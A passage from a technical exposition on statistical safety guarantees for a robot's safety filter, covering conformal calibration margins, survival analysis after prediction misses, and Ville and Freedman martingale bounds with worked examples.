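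The exact condition is worth using because Vovk's simpler version, based on Hoeffding's inequality (a general bound on averages), would require almost 15,000 errors for the same claim. A sharper formula that Hultberg and colleagues quote from later work by Duchi needs about 1,400. In control, *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) computes the size of the calibration set directly from the Beta distribution. The approach depends on splitting the data, however. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate outcome, cannot provide such guarantees.

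Even with high confidence in θ, the safety guarantee still decays geometrically over a mission. If errors are independent, θ must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ to keep the risk of any miss in an hour below 1%. Being 95% confident of that takes about 10.7 million calibration errors, three times as many as the guarantee that averages over calibrations needs, but the resulting guarantee applies to the specific margin used on the robot. Averaged over calibrations, this larger margin has a mission risk of about 0.33%.

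### What "anytime-valid" guarantees cover

Several recent methods offer guarantees that hold "at any time" or "uniformly over time". These phrases can refer to the moment when calibration stops, to a series of separate calibrations or to the steps of a mission. A robot on an endless mission seems to need a guarantee of the third kind.

Suppose an engineer records calibration errors one at a time, recomputes q after each and stops when the margin looks acceptable. Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that n is fixed in advance, so stopping when q happens to be small leads to too many misses. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, fix this by choosing a slightly higher rank for q, so that one new error is covered with probability at least 1 − α no matter when the engineer stops. Their proof splits an error budget over all possible stopping times.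 In simulated streams of 100,000 points with a 90% target, the lowest true coverage within each stream averaged 83.8% for ordinary split conformal prediction and 89.0% for their method.

This solves a calibration problem but doesn't stop misses from accumulating over a mission. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla describe the result as a set that contains about a fraction 1 − α of all future observations. With α = 0.01, a robot that uses the final margin for an hour can still have about 360 misses.

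Hultberg and colleagues prove a high-confidence version. With probability at least 1 − β, every margin computed as the calibration set grows has a true miss rate of at most α. A correction designed for a single sample size can't achieve this, because the true rate then rises above α infinitely often as data accumulate. The extra allowance needed is modest. It shrinks like √(log log n / n), and they prove that no faster rate works. The guarantee limits each margin's miss rate but doesn't rule out misses, so a robot that always uses the newest margin still has up to a 1% chance of a miss at each step.

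Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) give a guarantee on the outcomes themselves in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*. Their data arrive in batches, for example from hospitals that adopt a drug one after another. Each batch has its own calibration points and one new point to predict. The goal is to cover all the new points at once with probability at least 1 − α, however many batches arrive. They first prove that calibrating each batch separately in the standard way fails. If the batches are independent and each has at least 2/α − 1 calibration points, the coverage in each batch is below 1 − α/2, so the probability of covering all the new points soon falls below 1 − α (by the third batch when α = 0.01).

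The method uses e-values, which are non-negative random quantities with an expected value of at most 1. For each batch, it divides the new error by the average of all errors in the batch, including the new one, and multiplies these ratios across batches. By Ville's inequality, which applies to products of this kind, the probability that the running product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The prediction set for each batch therefore includes every error that would keep the product below 1/α.

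The guarantee holds for an unlimited number of batches, but the margins can be enormous. The method requires positive scores, so the robot would have to use the absolute size of its errors. With 199 calibration errors per batch and α = 0.01, the margin in the first batch is 199 times their average. If that average is 2 cm, the margin is about 4 metres. If the first new error is then no more than half its batch average, the margin for the second batch is infinite. Larger batches postpone this, and Gauthier and colleagues note that other e-values are possible. A robot would also need fresh calibration data for every new point, which might be feasible once per warehouse but not ten times a second.

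The induction for the safety filter needs a single margin, computed from one calibration set, that no error exceeds at any future step. For exchangeable errors without ties, the product formula rules this out on an endless mission. Even if the margin is the largest of the n recorded errors, the probability that no error exceeds it in T steps is only n/(n + T), which tends to zero as T grows. This holds even if the errors have a hard upper limit, because the largest recorded error will be slightly below it.

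### Errors along a real trajectory

The exact formula holds only if the errors are fully exchangeable, and errors along a real run usually are not. Taking each calibration error from a separate run does not make them exchangeable, because the 600 errors of a one-minute mission still come from a single run.

The formula can then be too high or too low. In the warehouse with one wet spot per lap, the chance of 100 steps without a miss is zero, but the formula gives at least 37% for α = 0.01. In the warehouse with occasional condensation, the chance of an hour without a miss is 99%, but the formula gives 0.27% with 99 calibration errors and practically zero with more.

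If the error distribution can also change without warning and by any amount, only an infinite margin can guarantee a low miss rate, even at a single step. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that for any method with finite margins and any chosen step, some change in the distribution at that step makes a miss almost certain. This is because the method must fix its margin before the error occurs, and the new distribution can put nearly all errors beyond that margin. Fang therefore controls averages of the miss rate over time, which a single bad step barely affects.

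## What one miss does to the robot

The calculations so far treat a mission as lost at its first miss, but the robot may well stay in the safe set after one. Whether it leaves depends on how large the miss is compared with the robot's distance from the edge of the set, and on how soon another miss follows.

### When a miss can cause an exit

The induction needs only a small change. By the definition of the error and the robust barrier condition,

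h_{k+1} = p_{k+1} − e_k ≥ a·h_k − (e_k − q).

When a miss occurs, the bracketed term is the excess error, the amount by which the error exceeds the margin. The robot can leave the safe set in that step only if the excess error is larger than a·h_k. With a = 0.9, the excess error must be more than 1.8 m at a distance of 2 m, but only more than 4.5 cm at 5 cm.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses the same filter but chooses the margin from data that the robot collects as it drives. Its bound on a mission's exit probability still counts every miss as an exit. One of its maze simulations allows a 30% chance of a miss at each step and a 20% chance that this limit fails. With these values, the bound reaches 100% five steps after the robot could first use a margin chosen this way.

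The protection that distance gives depends on how close the robot usually is to the obstacle. Suppose the task controller always pushes towards the obstacle, so the predicted distance is always the minimum the filter allows, p_{k+1} = a·h_k + q. If the model overpredicts by b on average, the actual distance settles around (q − b)/(1 − a). With q = 5 cm and no bias, that is 50 cm, and only an excess of more than 45 cm can cause contact. If the model overpredicts by 4 cm at every step, which the margin covers, the robot settles at 10 cm, and an excess of just over 9 cm can cause contact.

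The effect of a miss also depends on the contraction factor a. With a = 0, the filter lets the robot plan to within q of the obstacle in a single step, and any error above q then takes it out of the safe set. If the controller always plans this close, every miss makes the robot unsafe, so the probability of staying safe equals the probability of no miss.

In *Where to Put Safety?*, Beger, Chen and Hirche (2026) calculate how much prediction error a step can tolerate without violating the barrier condition, and note that this amount shrinks near the boundary. A filter on the robot tolerates more error than one on a remote computer, because the remote filter has to predict from an old measurement.

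### Recovering between misses

Suppose a miss takes the robot from 50 cm to 20 cm. An error of 30 cm in a tenth of a second probably means the obstacle moved, as when a forklift backs towards the robot at 3 m/s. The filter now requires a predicted distance of at least 0.9 × 20 + 5 = 23 cm, so the robot has to retreat. If the next predictions are accurate, the shortfall from 50 cm shrinks by a tenth at each step, and the robot is back at 46 cm after two seconds.

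Coverage alone doesn't guarantee this recovery, because it only means the error is at most q. If the error is always the full 5 cm, the distance keeps falling by a tenth at each step and is below 10 cm after seven steps. The robot regains its distance only if ordinary errors are well below the margin.

If a second 30 cm error comes within three steps of the first, while the robot is still recovering, the robot hits the obstacle. If it comes at the fourth step, the robot has retreated far enough to avoid the obstacle by 3 mm. If misses are independent with α = 0.01 and the model is otherwise accurate, two misses occur within three steps of each other after about 3,500 steps on average, or just under six minutes.

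### A larger set that the robot never leaves

Suppose that the excess error never exceeds some limit L. Then h_{k+1} ≥ a·h_k − L at every step, whether or not the step is a miss. If h_k ≥ −L/(1 − a), it follows that

h_{k+1} ≥ −a·L/(1 − a) − L = −L/(1 − a).

A robot that starts in the enlarged set h ≥ −L/(1 − a) therefore never leaves it, however many misses it has. With a = 0.9 and L = 0.1 m, the enlarged set extends 1 m past the boundary. To rule out contact, the designer can place the boundary 1 m from the obstacle by defining h as the distance to the obstacle minus 1 m.

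Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, define it as forward invariance of a slightly larger set, whose size depends on the size of the disturbance. They were responding to cases such as lane keeping, where small sensing errors took cars over the edge of narrow lanes. Engineers usually added a buffer but had no way to calculate how large it should be. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the idea to humanoid robots with disturbed control inputs.

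Not every safe controller has this property. Kolathaya and Ames give an example in which a state x must stay at or below 2. Their first controller keeps it there when there are no disturbances, but a constant disturbance of size 1 makes x grow without limit. A modified controller keeps x below 2.25 under the same disturbance. The robot's filter has the property because an excess error lowers h by at most its own size, and the contraction factor then shrinks the effect by a tenth at each later step.

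This shrinking also makes the enlarged set very conservative when misses are rare. If the robot starts at the boundary, one miss takes it at most 10 cm past, and ten in a row take it at most 65 cm past. If misses are always at least ten steps apart, it never goes more than L/(1 − a¹⁰), or about 15 cm, past the boundary. Only an endless run of the largest possible misses brings it close to 1 m past.

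Cosner and colleagues simulate a system with a = 0.99 and random disturbances of at most 1 unit. Its enlarged set extends 100 units past the boundary, but the state's long-run standard deviation is only about 4 units, even with the most variable disturbance they tried. Probabilistic bounds that use the typical size of the errors can be much tighter.

L has to come from physics, because calibration controls how often errors exceed q but not by how much. For example, if speed limits in the warehouse rule out errors above 30 cm, L is 25 cm and the enlarged set extends 2.5 m past the boundary. A designer who knows the largest possible error could also use it as the margin, as worst-case designs do.

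### Failures that take several misses in a row

Some systems fail only after several misses in a row. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software stops tracking the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash.

Take a simpler case, in which the robot fully recovers from a miss if the next step is covered, but leaves the safe set if the next step is also a miss. Misses are independent with α = 0.01. Let m₀ be the expected number of steps to failure after a covered step, and m₁ the expected number after a single miss. Then

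m₀ = 1 + 0.99·m₀ + 0.01·m₁,
m₁ = 1 + 0.99·m₀.

The solution is m₀ = 10,100 and m₁ = 10,000. Saglam and Byl (2014), in *First Passage Value*, do the same calculation for a coin that lands heads 1% of the time, counting tosses until two heads in a row. At ten steps a second, 10,100 steps take 17 minutes, while the first miss comes after ten seconds on average. If failure takes three misses in a row, the mean time rises to 1,010,100 steps, or 28 hours.

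A robot that can tolerate one miss also needs far less calibration data. Keeping the mission risk to 1% over an hour now requires α² ≈ 0.01/36,000, or α ≈ 0.053%, which takes about 1,900 calibration errors instead of 3.6 million. The true risk is higher because all steps share one margin. With the smallest permitted calibration set, the average of the squared miss rate is about twice the square of the average miss rate, so the mission risk averages nearly 2%.

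All of this depends on the misses being independent. Now keep the overall miss rate at 1%, but let a miss follow a miss half the time. For the overall rate to stay the same, a miss must follow a covered step only 0.505% of the time. The equations become

m₀ = 1 + 0.99495·m₀ + 0.00505·m₁,
m₁ = 1 + 0.5·m₀,

and m₀ falls to about 398 steps, or 40 seconds. The table also includes a milder case, in which a miss follows a miss 10% of the time. All times are averages, counted from a covered step.

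| Chance of a miss after a miss | First miss | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 steps (10 s) | 10,100 (17 min) | 1,010,100 (28 h) |
| 10% | 110 steps (11 s) | 1,110 (1.9 min) | 11,110 (19 min) |
| 50% | 198 steps (20 s) | 398 (40 s) | 798 (80 s) |

Clustering delays the first miss, which helps a robot that fails at its first miss, but it greatly shortens the life of a robot that can absorb isolated misses. At a 1% miss rate, each further consecutive miss that the robot can tolerate multiplies its mean time to failure by about 100 if misses are independent, but only doubles it if half of all misses lead to another. The car that crashes after 14 missed detections in a row would last a mean of about 10²⁸ steps with independent misses. With clustered misses it would last 1.6 million steps, or less than two days at ten steps a second.

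Whether misses cluster therefore matters as much as how often they occur. With the 50% clustering, keeping the risk of two misses in a row during an hour to 1% would take about 900,000 calibration errors, compared with 1,900 if misses were independent.

Clustering is easy to find in real forecasts. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (Mariya, 2026) compares eight ways of constructing 90% intervals for temperature on a global grid over 1,086 days. For each method, Mariya measured how often a miss followed a miss at the same place the day before, and compared this with the rate after shuffling the days. Misses clustered in time with all eight methods, including those calibrated separately for each place, whose overall coverage was close to 90%. The clustering appeared in forecasts from a small neural network and in the European weather centre's operational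 forecasts.

Results from weather forecasts a day apart may not carry over to robot predictions a tenth of a second apart, but a designer can run the same test on a robot's logs. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses another check, comparing the miss rate in each short window with the target, because overall coverage can be good even when one window is full of misses.

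### The decay rate

Real robots recover gradually, so a count of consecutive misses is usually too crude. A designer can instead divide the safe distances into narrow bands and estimate the probability of moving from each band to each other band in one step. The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If misses cluster, the state must also include whether the last step was a miss.

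Let Q be the matrix of these probabilities, with safe states only. Where an exit is possible, the row adds up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance of leaving the safe set at that step. If the row vector π holds the probabilities of the starting states and **1** is a column of ones, then

P(no exit in T steps) = π·Q^T·**1** ≈ C·λ^T for large T.

Here Q^T is the product of T copies of Q, λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q, and C is a constant that depends on the start. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a particular vector. After many steps only the largest eigenvalue matters, and it gives the share of remaining robots that survive each further step.

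If misses are independent and the robot fails after two in a row, Q has the rows (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0). Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the larger solution of λ² − 0.99λ − 0.0099 = 0, which is about 0.999901. The robot then has a 94% chance of running for a minute without failure and a 2.8% chance of running for an hour. With the 50% clustering, λ is about 0.99748, and the chance of surviving a minute drops to 22%.

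The mean time to failure is close to 1/(1 − λ), but Saglam and Byl show that when λ is close to 1, the standard deviation of the lifetime is almost as large as the mean. With a mean of 17 minutes, half of the robots fail within 12 minutes and 1% within about ten seconds. Keeping the risk of failure within an hour to 1% requires a mean of about 100 hours.

Tolerating misses thus slows the decay in the robot's chance of survival, often enormously, but stops it only if λ = 1. That requires a set of safe states that no sequence of misses can take the robot out of. Input-to-state safety provides one if the whole enlarged set is clear of the obstacle.

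Researchers on walking robots have used this analysis for years. In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) point out that a simple walking robot on rough ground will eventually fall but may walk for a very long time first. They call such systems "metastable", a term from physics. One of their models is a rimless wheel, a hub with eight spokes that rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. The slope averages 8° and varies randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 1.5°. They divide the wheel's speed into 250 values and add a "fallen" state that the wheel cannot leave.

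Byl and Tedrake include the fallen state in their matrix, so the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the second largest, 0.999998446, is the decay rate. At that rate, the robot takes about 643,600 steps on average before it falls. The third eigenvalue is about 0.5, so roughly half of the starting speed's influence disappears at each step, and nearly every starting speed leads to the same mean time.

Most of the wheel's falls came from sudden jumps out of ordinary speeds, not from gradual slowing. A robot at its usual distance that has one very large error fails in much the same way. Better recovery between misses does little to prevent such failures. But the amount of noise mattered greatly. A two-legged model walked about 180,000 steps on average when the slope varied by 0.5°, but fewer than 400 when it varied by 1°.

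A fine grid becomes impractical when the state has many variables, so Byl and Tedrake suggest estimating the mean time to failure with reinforcement learning, possibly on the real robot and without a model. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) still uses a grid and eigenvalues, but applies them to walking controllers that a neural network has learned.

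For the warehouse robot, finding the transition probabilities may be harder than computing the eigenvalue. Each band needs its own miss rate, and beside a glass wall that rate may be far higher than marginal coverage suggests. The probabilities an engineer measures on one day may also be wrong on another. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models a car's missed detections as a Markov chain with known rates, but notes that the rates may change with weather, traffic and lighting.

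### When no acceptable action is left

The robot can recover from a miss only if the filter still has an acceptable action afterward. Many guarantees assume that it does. Trakas and colleagues assume a known margin that leaves an acceptable action in every state. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) assumes that safe inputs exist at every step, and notes that this is a property of the controller and its margins, not of the conformal predictor. Beger and colleagues warn that filters that look only one step ahead can react too late and run out of acceptable actions.

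The enlarged set makes this assumption more demanding. At a distance h, the robot must plan to retreat by q − (1 − a)·h in one step. This is 5 cm at the boundary but 15 cm when the robot is 1 m past it, which requires a reversing speed of 1.5 m/s. A robot that can reverse at only 0.5 m/s has an acceptable action everywhere in the safe set and nowhere outside it. Once past the boundary, it can retreat at full speed, and covered steps then take it no further out. But each new miss can move it another L outward, and the total distance has no limit.

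A miss can also make a crash unavoidable well before it happens. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If a miss leaves it 9.5 m from a wall, it hits the wall about a second and a half later at 2.2 m/s, even if the model predicts all 15 remaining steps perfectly. The designer has to count such states as failures in the Markov chain. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate where these states begin, and notes that crossing the estimated boundary doesn't prove that failure is inevitable, because the estimate may be wrong.

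Designers can calibrate against this kind of miss directly. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* calls an action a hazard if a fixed backup policy can't bring the robot to safety afterwards, and calibrates the filter so that the robot takes such an action with probability at most δ at one step. This counts only the most serious mistakes. After one of them, the designer can't rely on the distance to the obstacle or on later covered steps to protect the robot, so the risk over a mission can again grow in proportion to its length.

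## Martingale bounds on leaving the safe set

To compute a survival probability from the Markov chain of safe distances, the designer must know how likely the robot is to move from each band of distances to every other. A coarser method needs little more than the average change of h in one step. It tracks the safety distance instead of counting misses, so a miss that brings the robot from 50 cm to 40 cm counts as a loss of 10 cm, not a failure. The method uses a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value.

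### Ville's inequality

Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, compares a supermartingale to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game. Whatever has happened so far, the average fortune after the next round is no greater than the present one. A gambler who starts with 5 coins and cannot go into debt has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10. If the chance were 60%, a gambler who stopped on reaching 10 would end with at least 6 coins on average, but the average cannot exceed the 5 coins the gambler started with.

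Ville's inequality is the general form. If W is a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at a known value W_0, then for any level w > 0

P(W_k > w for some k) ≤ W_0/w.

The inequality can be proved for a mission of T steps by stopping the process at the first step where W exceeds w, or at step T if it never does. The value doesn't change after stopping, so the expected final value is still at most W_0. The final value is above w in runs where W exceeded w and at least zero in the others, so the expected final value is at least w times the probability of exceeding w within T steps. That product is therefore at most W_0, and dividing by w gives the inequality. Since T does not appear in it, the same bound holds for a run of any length.

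### Two bounds for a finite mission

For a robot the danger is that h falls, so the proof has to turn h upside down. Suppose that h never exceeds a ceiling B, such as the greatest distance from the obstacle that the room allows. Suppose also that h loses at most c per step on average, whatever has happened before:

E[h_{k+1} | past] ≥ h_k − c.

Now define

W_k = B − h_k + c(T − k).

The last term is a reserve for the losses still to come. At each step B − h rises by at most c on average, while the reserve shrinks by exactly c, so W is a supermartingale. It is never negative because h ≤ B. If the robot leaves the safe set at step k, then h_k < 0 and W_k > B. Ville's inequality with w = B gives

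P(exit within T steps) ≤ 1 − (h_0 − cT)/B.

The other case is a filter that enforces the barrier condition on average, so that E[h_{k+1} | past] ≥ a·h_k. The losses are now proportional to the distance, and the right choice is

W_k = B/a^T − h_k/a^k.

Dividing by a^k cancels the contraction, so h_k/a^k does not fall on average and W does not rise. An exit means W_k > B/a^T, and therefore

P(exit within T steps) ≤ 1 − a^T·h_0/B.

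In both cases the condition only has to hold inside the safe set, because the proof can stop the process at the first exit.

Neither bound can be smaller than 1 − h_0/B, even for a mission of a single step. A robot that starts halfway to the ceiling therefore gets a bound of at least 50%, even if it moves only a few centimetres at a time. Kushner points out that the inequality can hold with equality if one knows only the supermartingale property. For example, let h start at 5 and jump at the next step either to 10 or to just below 0, with equal probability, and then stay there. The expected value of h hardly changes, but the robot leaves the safe set half the time. The two conditions allow this behaviour, although no robot moves like this.

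The proportional bound is also very sensitive to the contraction factor. With a = 0.9, if a robot starts 2 m from the obstacle in a room where B = 4 m, the bound on its probability of leaving the safe set is 83% after one second and 99.7% after five. The filter allows the robot to close a tenth of its remaining distance to the obstacle at every step, and the bound must hold even if it always does so.

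### From stochastic stability to barrier functions

Control theorists developed these bounds long before safety filters. *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems* (Kushner, 1966) gave a method for bounding the probability that a function of a random system's state reaches a given level within a given time. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2004) applied the idea to safety. Its barrier certificate is a function of the state whose existence proves an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set. For systems with polynomial dynamics, convex optimisation can find both the function and the bound.

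That certificate had to be a true supermartingale, which corresponds to c = 0. In *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Steinhardt and Tedrake object that no such function exists unless the noise dies away near the point where the system should settle. A robot holding its distance from a shelf, for example, still has prediction errors there. Steinhardt and Tedrake instead let the function rise by up to c per step on average, call the result a c-martingale, and obtain the linear bound above. Their main contribution is an algorithm that searches for good functions, which Kushner's theory lacked. One test problem is a pendulum that must stay near upright for an hour, or 360,000 steps. They acknowledge that Kushner's bound has the better form, because its success probability decays exponentially with time instead of linearly.

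Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, returned to Kushner's form by letting the expected loss depend on the state. This can make the bound much tighter. For example, if a = 0.999, B = 10 and h_0 = 5, the expected loss per step is at most 0.01, reached when h is at its ceiling B. Assuming a loss of 0.01 at every step gives a linear bound that reaches 100% after 500 steps, when the proportional bound is 70%.

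These authors mostly verified a finished controller offline. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, rewrote Kushner's result for a filter that enforces its condition during operation. If the expected next h is at least a·h_k + d for some d ≥ 0, their bound becomes

P(exit within T steps) ≤ 1 − (h_0/B)·(a + d/B)^T.

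A margin provides such a d. If the model's errors average zero regardless of what happened before, the robust barrier condition with q = 5 cm keeps the expected next distance at least 5 cm above a·h_k. For the robot in the 4 m room, this lowers the one-second bound on the probability of leaving the safe set only from 83% to 80%.

They also warn that a filter enforcing the condition can overestimate the average of h if it predicts the average next state and evaluates h there. By Jensen's inequality, this happens when h is concave (curves downwards). The warehouse robot avoids the problem because its model predicts the distance directly.

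### Barrier bounds as approximate dynamic programming

Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) explain where these bounds lose accuracy in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*. Let V_k(x) be the probability that a system in state x at step k leaves the safe set by step T. For an unsafe state, V_k is 1. For a safe state, V_T is 0, and at earlier steps V_k(x) is the expected value of V_{k+1} at the next state. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, would give the exact exit probability V_0(x_0), but the calculation has to cover infinitely many states.

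A barrier bound makes two simplifications. It starts from a convenient function b that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, instead of the function that is exactly 1 there and 0 elsewhere. It then replaces the expectation at each state by one number β, the largest expected increase of b from any safe state. The result is

P(exit within T steps) ≤ b(x_0) + βT.

With b = 1 − h/B and β = c/B, this is the linear bound from Ville's inequality. The bound grows at every step by the amount needed for the worst state in the safe set, even if the system almost never goes there.

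Laurenti and Lahijanian illustrate the trade-off with a random walk whose steps are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The walk starts within 0.25 of zero and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. Its true probability of success is about 99%. The choice of b that seems most accurate, exactly 1 outside the interval and 0 inside, gives a guarantee of zero, because a walk at the edge leaves at the next step with a probability of about one half, which makes β one half. A fourth-degree polynomial chosen by optimisation guarantees 82.75%.

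They compare this with dividing the interval into cells and assuming the worst transition probabilities within each cell. This resembles the banded Markov chain but gives a guaranteed bound instead of an estimate. Cells 0.1 wide give a guaranteed bound of 75.6%, lower than the polynomial's, but cells 0.02 wide give 97.5%. As the cells shrink, the bound converges to the true value, whereas barrier bounds generally do not. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

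Liu and colleagues call it a major limitation of barrier functions that the designer has to construct one that belongs to the martingale family and also matches the safety requirement. Even then, the designer cannot tell how far the bound is from the true probability. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding an upper bound on the probability of staying safe, using functions that need not be bounded above.

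### Freedman's inequality

The jump from 5 to either 10 or 0 shows what Ville's inequality leaves out. A designer who knows that h moves only a little at each step can do much better. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner and colleagues do this with Freedman's inequality, which dates from 1975 and needs two more numbers:

- D, the most that h can fall below its expected value in one step;
- σ², the largest variance that h can have in one step, given the past.

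Let V = σ²T be the total variance over the mission. Let s be the distance left after the expected losses, which is h_0 − cT in the linear case and a^T·h_0 in the proportional case. As long as s is not negative,

P(exit within T steps) ≤ (V/(sD + V))^((sD + V)/D²) · e^(s/D).

The ceiling B has disappeared. This is convenient because a distance to an obstacle in open space has no natural upper limit.

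Freedman's proof uses the same argument as Ville's but applies it to an exponential. Let M_k be the total amount by which h has fallen short of its expected changes up to step k, divided by D. For any γ > 0, the process

exp(γM_k − (e^γ − 1 − γ)·(variance of M accumulated so far))

is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative. An exit requires M to reach at least s/D, which makes the exponential very large unless the accumulated variance is large too. The probability of an exit is therefore small, and choosing the best γ gives the formula.

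Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is at least as good as Ville's whenever

sD ≥ σ²T and s ≤ B − 2.6D.

In words, the total variance must be small compared with the remaining distance, and that distance must be a few jumps less than the ceiling. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Freedman's bound is often tighter than Ville's even when they don't hold. It is looser when the noise is large at every step. With B = 10, s = 4, D = 1, σ = 1 and T = 100, Freedman's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set is 92%, while Ville's is 60%.

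They also compare Freedman's bound with input-to-state safety, which guarantees that the system stays in an enlarged safe set but gives no probability of staying in a smaller one. They simulated a system with a = 0.99 and disturbances of at most 1 unit, drawn from a uniform distribution, a truncated Gaussian, and a skewed distribution that takes the value −1 with probability 1/6 and 0.2 otherwise. For all three, the exit frequencies over 1,000 samples stayed below Freedman's bound.

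The bound's usefulness depends on the length of the run. Suppose the system starts at the boundary and the variance is 1/3, as it is for the uniform disturbance. Over 100 steps, the worst case is 63 units past the boundary, and the formula limits the probability of going more than 40 units past to 0.3%. Over 400 steps, the worst case is 98 units, and the limit on the probability of coming close to it is still 91%, although the real system rarely strays more than about ten units. By then, the factor a^T has reduced s to almost nothing.

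Their main example is a simulated two-legged robot that takes three steps a second and must walk around a circular obstacle while random disturbances push it off course. Ville's bound does not apply because h, the distance to the obstacle, has no upper limit. They ran 5,000 trials and compared the collision frequencies with Freedman's bound for several disturbance sizes and contraction factors. The bound worsened gradually as the disturbances grew, while a worst-case analysis could only give the earliest time at which a collision was possible.

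Suppose the robot starts 1 m from the obstacle, each disturbance is at most 5 cm and a = 1. If every disturbance pushed straight towards the obstacle, the robot could reach it in 20 steps, or about seven seconds. But with Cosner and colleagues' values for D and σ², Freedman's inequality limits the probability of a collision within ten seconds to 0.02%. They say that their guarantees are not necessarily tight, and suggest changing h inside the safe set to improve them.

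### From a miss rate to an expected loss

To use these bounds with a conformal margin, the designer has to convert a miss rate into an average loss of distance. The following derivation does not come from any of the papers above.

As before, h_{k+1} ≥ a·h_k − (e_k − q), where the bracket is positive only on a miss. Suppose that the excess error never exceeds L and that the chance of a miss at the next step is at most α, given everything that has happened so far. Then

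E[h_{k+1} | past] ≥ a·h_k − αL.

With a = 1 this is the linear condition with c = αL. With a < 1, the 2023 result of Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues gives

P(exit within T steps) ≤ 1 − a^T·h_0/B + (αL/B)·(1 − a^T)/(1 − a).

A robot starts 50 cm from an obstacle and can never be more than 1 m away. Each step where the error bound fails brings it 10 cm closer, and steps where the bound holds leave its distance unchanged. In units of 10 cm, h_0 = 5, B = 10 and L = 1. The mission lasts ten seconds, which gives T = 100, and α = 0.01.

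The union bound on the probability of any miss is αT = 1, which guarantees nothing. With c = αL = 0.01, Ville's bound is 1 − (5 − 1)/10 = 0.60.

For Freedman's bound, the expected loss is 0.01 and a miss costs 1, so D = 0.99. The variance per step is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which makes V = 0.99, and s is 5 − 1 = 4. Then sD + V = 4.95, and the bound is

(0.99/4.95)^(4.95/0.9801) · e^(4/0.99) ≈ 0.2^5.05 · e^4.04 ≈ 0.017.

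Five misses leave the robot at h = 0, which is still in the safe set, so an exit takes six. If the misses are independent, the exact probability of six or more in 100 steps is 0.0005.

The table repeats the calculation for other mission lengths.

| Steps T | Union bound on any miss | Ville | Freedman | Exact, independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.0008 | 0.00001 |
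| 100 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.0005 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.083 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |

Ville's bound is worse than the union bound for missions of up to 55 steps, because it cannot go below 1 − h_0/B. The ceiling B is also higher than it needs to be. This robot never gets further away than it started, so B = 5 is just as valid and gives 0.20 at 100 steps instead of 0.60. Freedman's bound is far better at first, but it too reaches 1 at step 500, when the expected losses equal the starting distance. Tracking the distance makes the guarantee last five times as long as the union bound does, because the robot can miss five times without leaving the safe set.

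This also reduces the calibration data needed. For an hour-long mission with a 1% risk, Freedman's bound allows 0.87 expected misses, so α can be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. Calibrating to that level takes about 41,000 held-out errors, compared with 3.6 million for the union bound. But this reduction depends on two assumptions that conformal calibration does not provide.

### The size of a miss

Calibration limits only how often misses occur, so it cannot supply L. Suppose the miss rate stays at 1%, but one miss in ten causes a loss of 6 units instead of 1. A single large miss is then enough to take the robot out of the safe set. The probability of this within 100 steps is at least 9.5%, although the calibration procedure returns the same kind of margin with the same coverage guarantee.

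The calibration errors may contain no evidence about how far an error can exceed q. With 99 errors and α = 0.01, none exceeds q. With 999 errors, nine do, which gives a rough idea of the size of a typical miss but very little information about a rare large one.

As with the enlarged set, L has to come from physics. Ville's bound uses only the average loss per step, so a designer who could show that this average is at most c, given any past, would not need a hard limit on single misses. Freedman's bound does need one, because D appears in its formula.

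### Coverage given the history

The derivation also assumed that the chance of a miss is at most α whatever has happened before, which marginal coverage does not guarantee.

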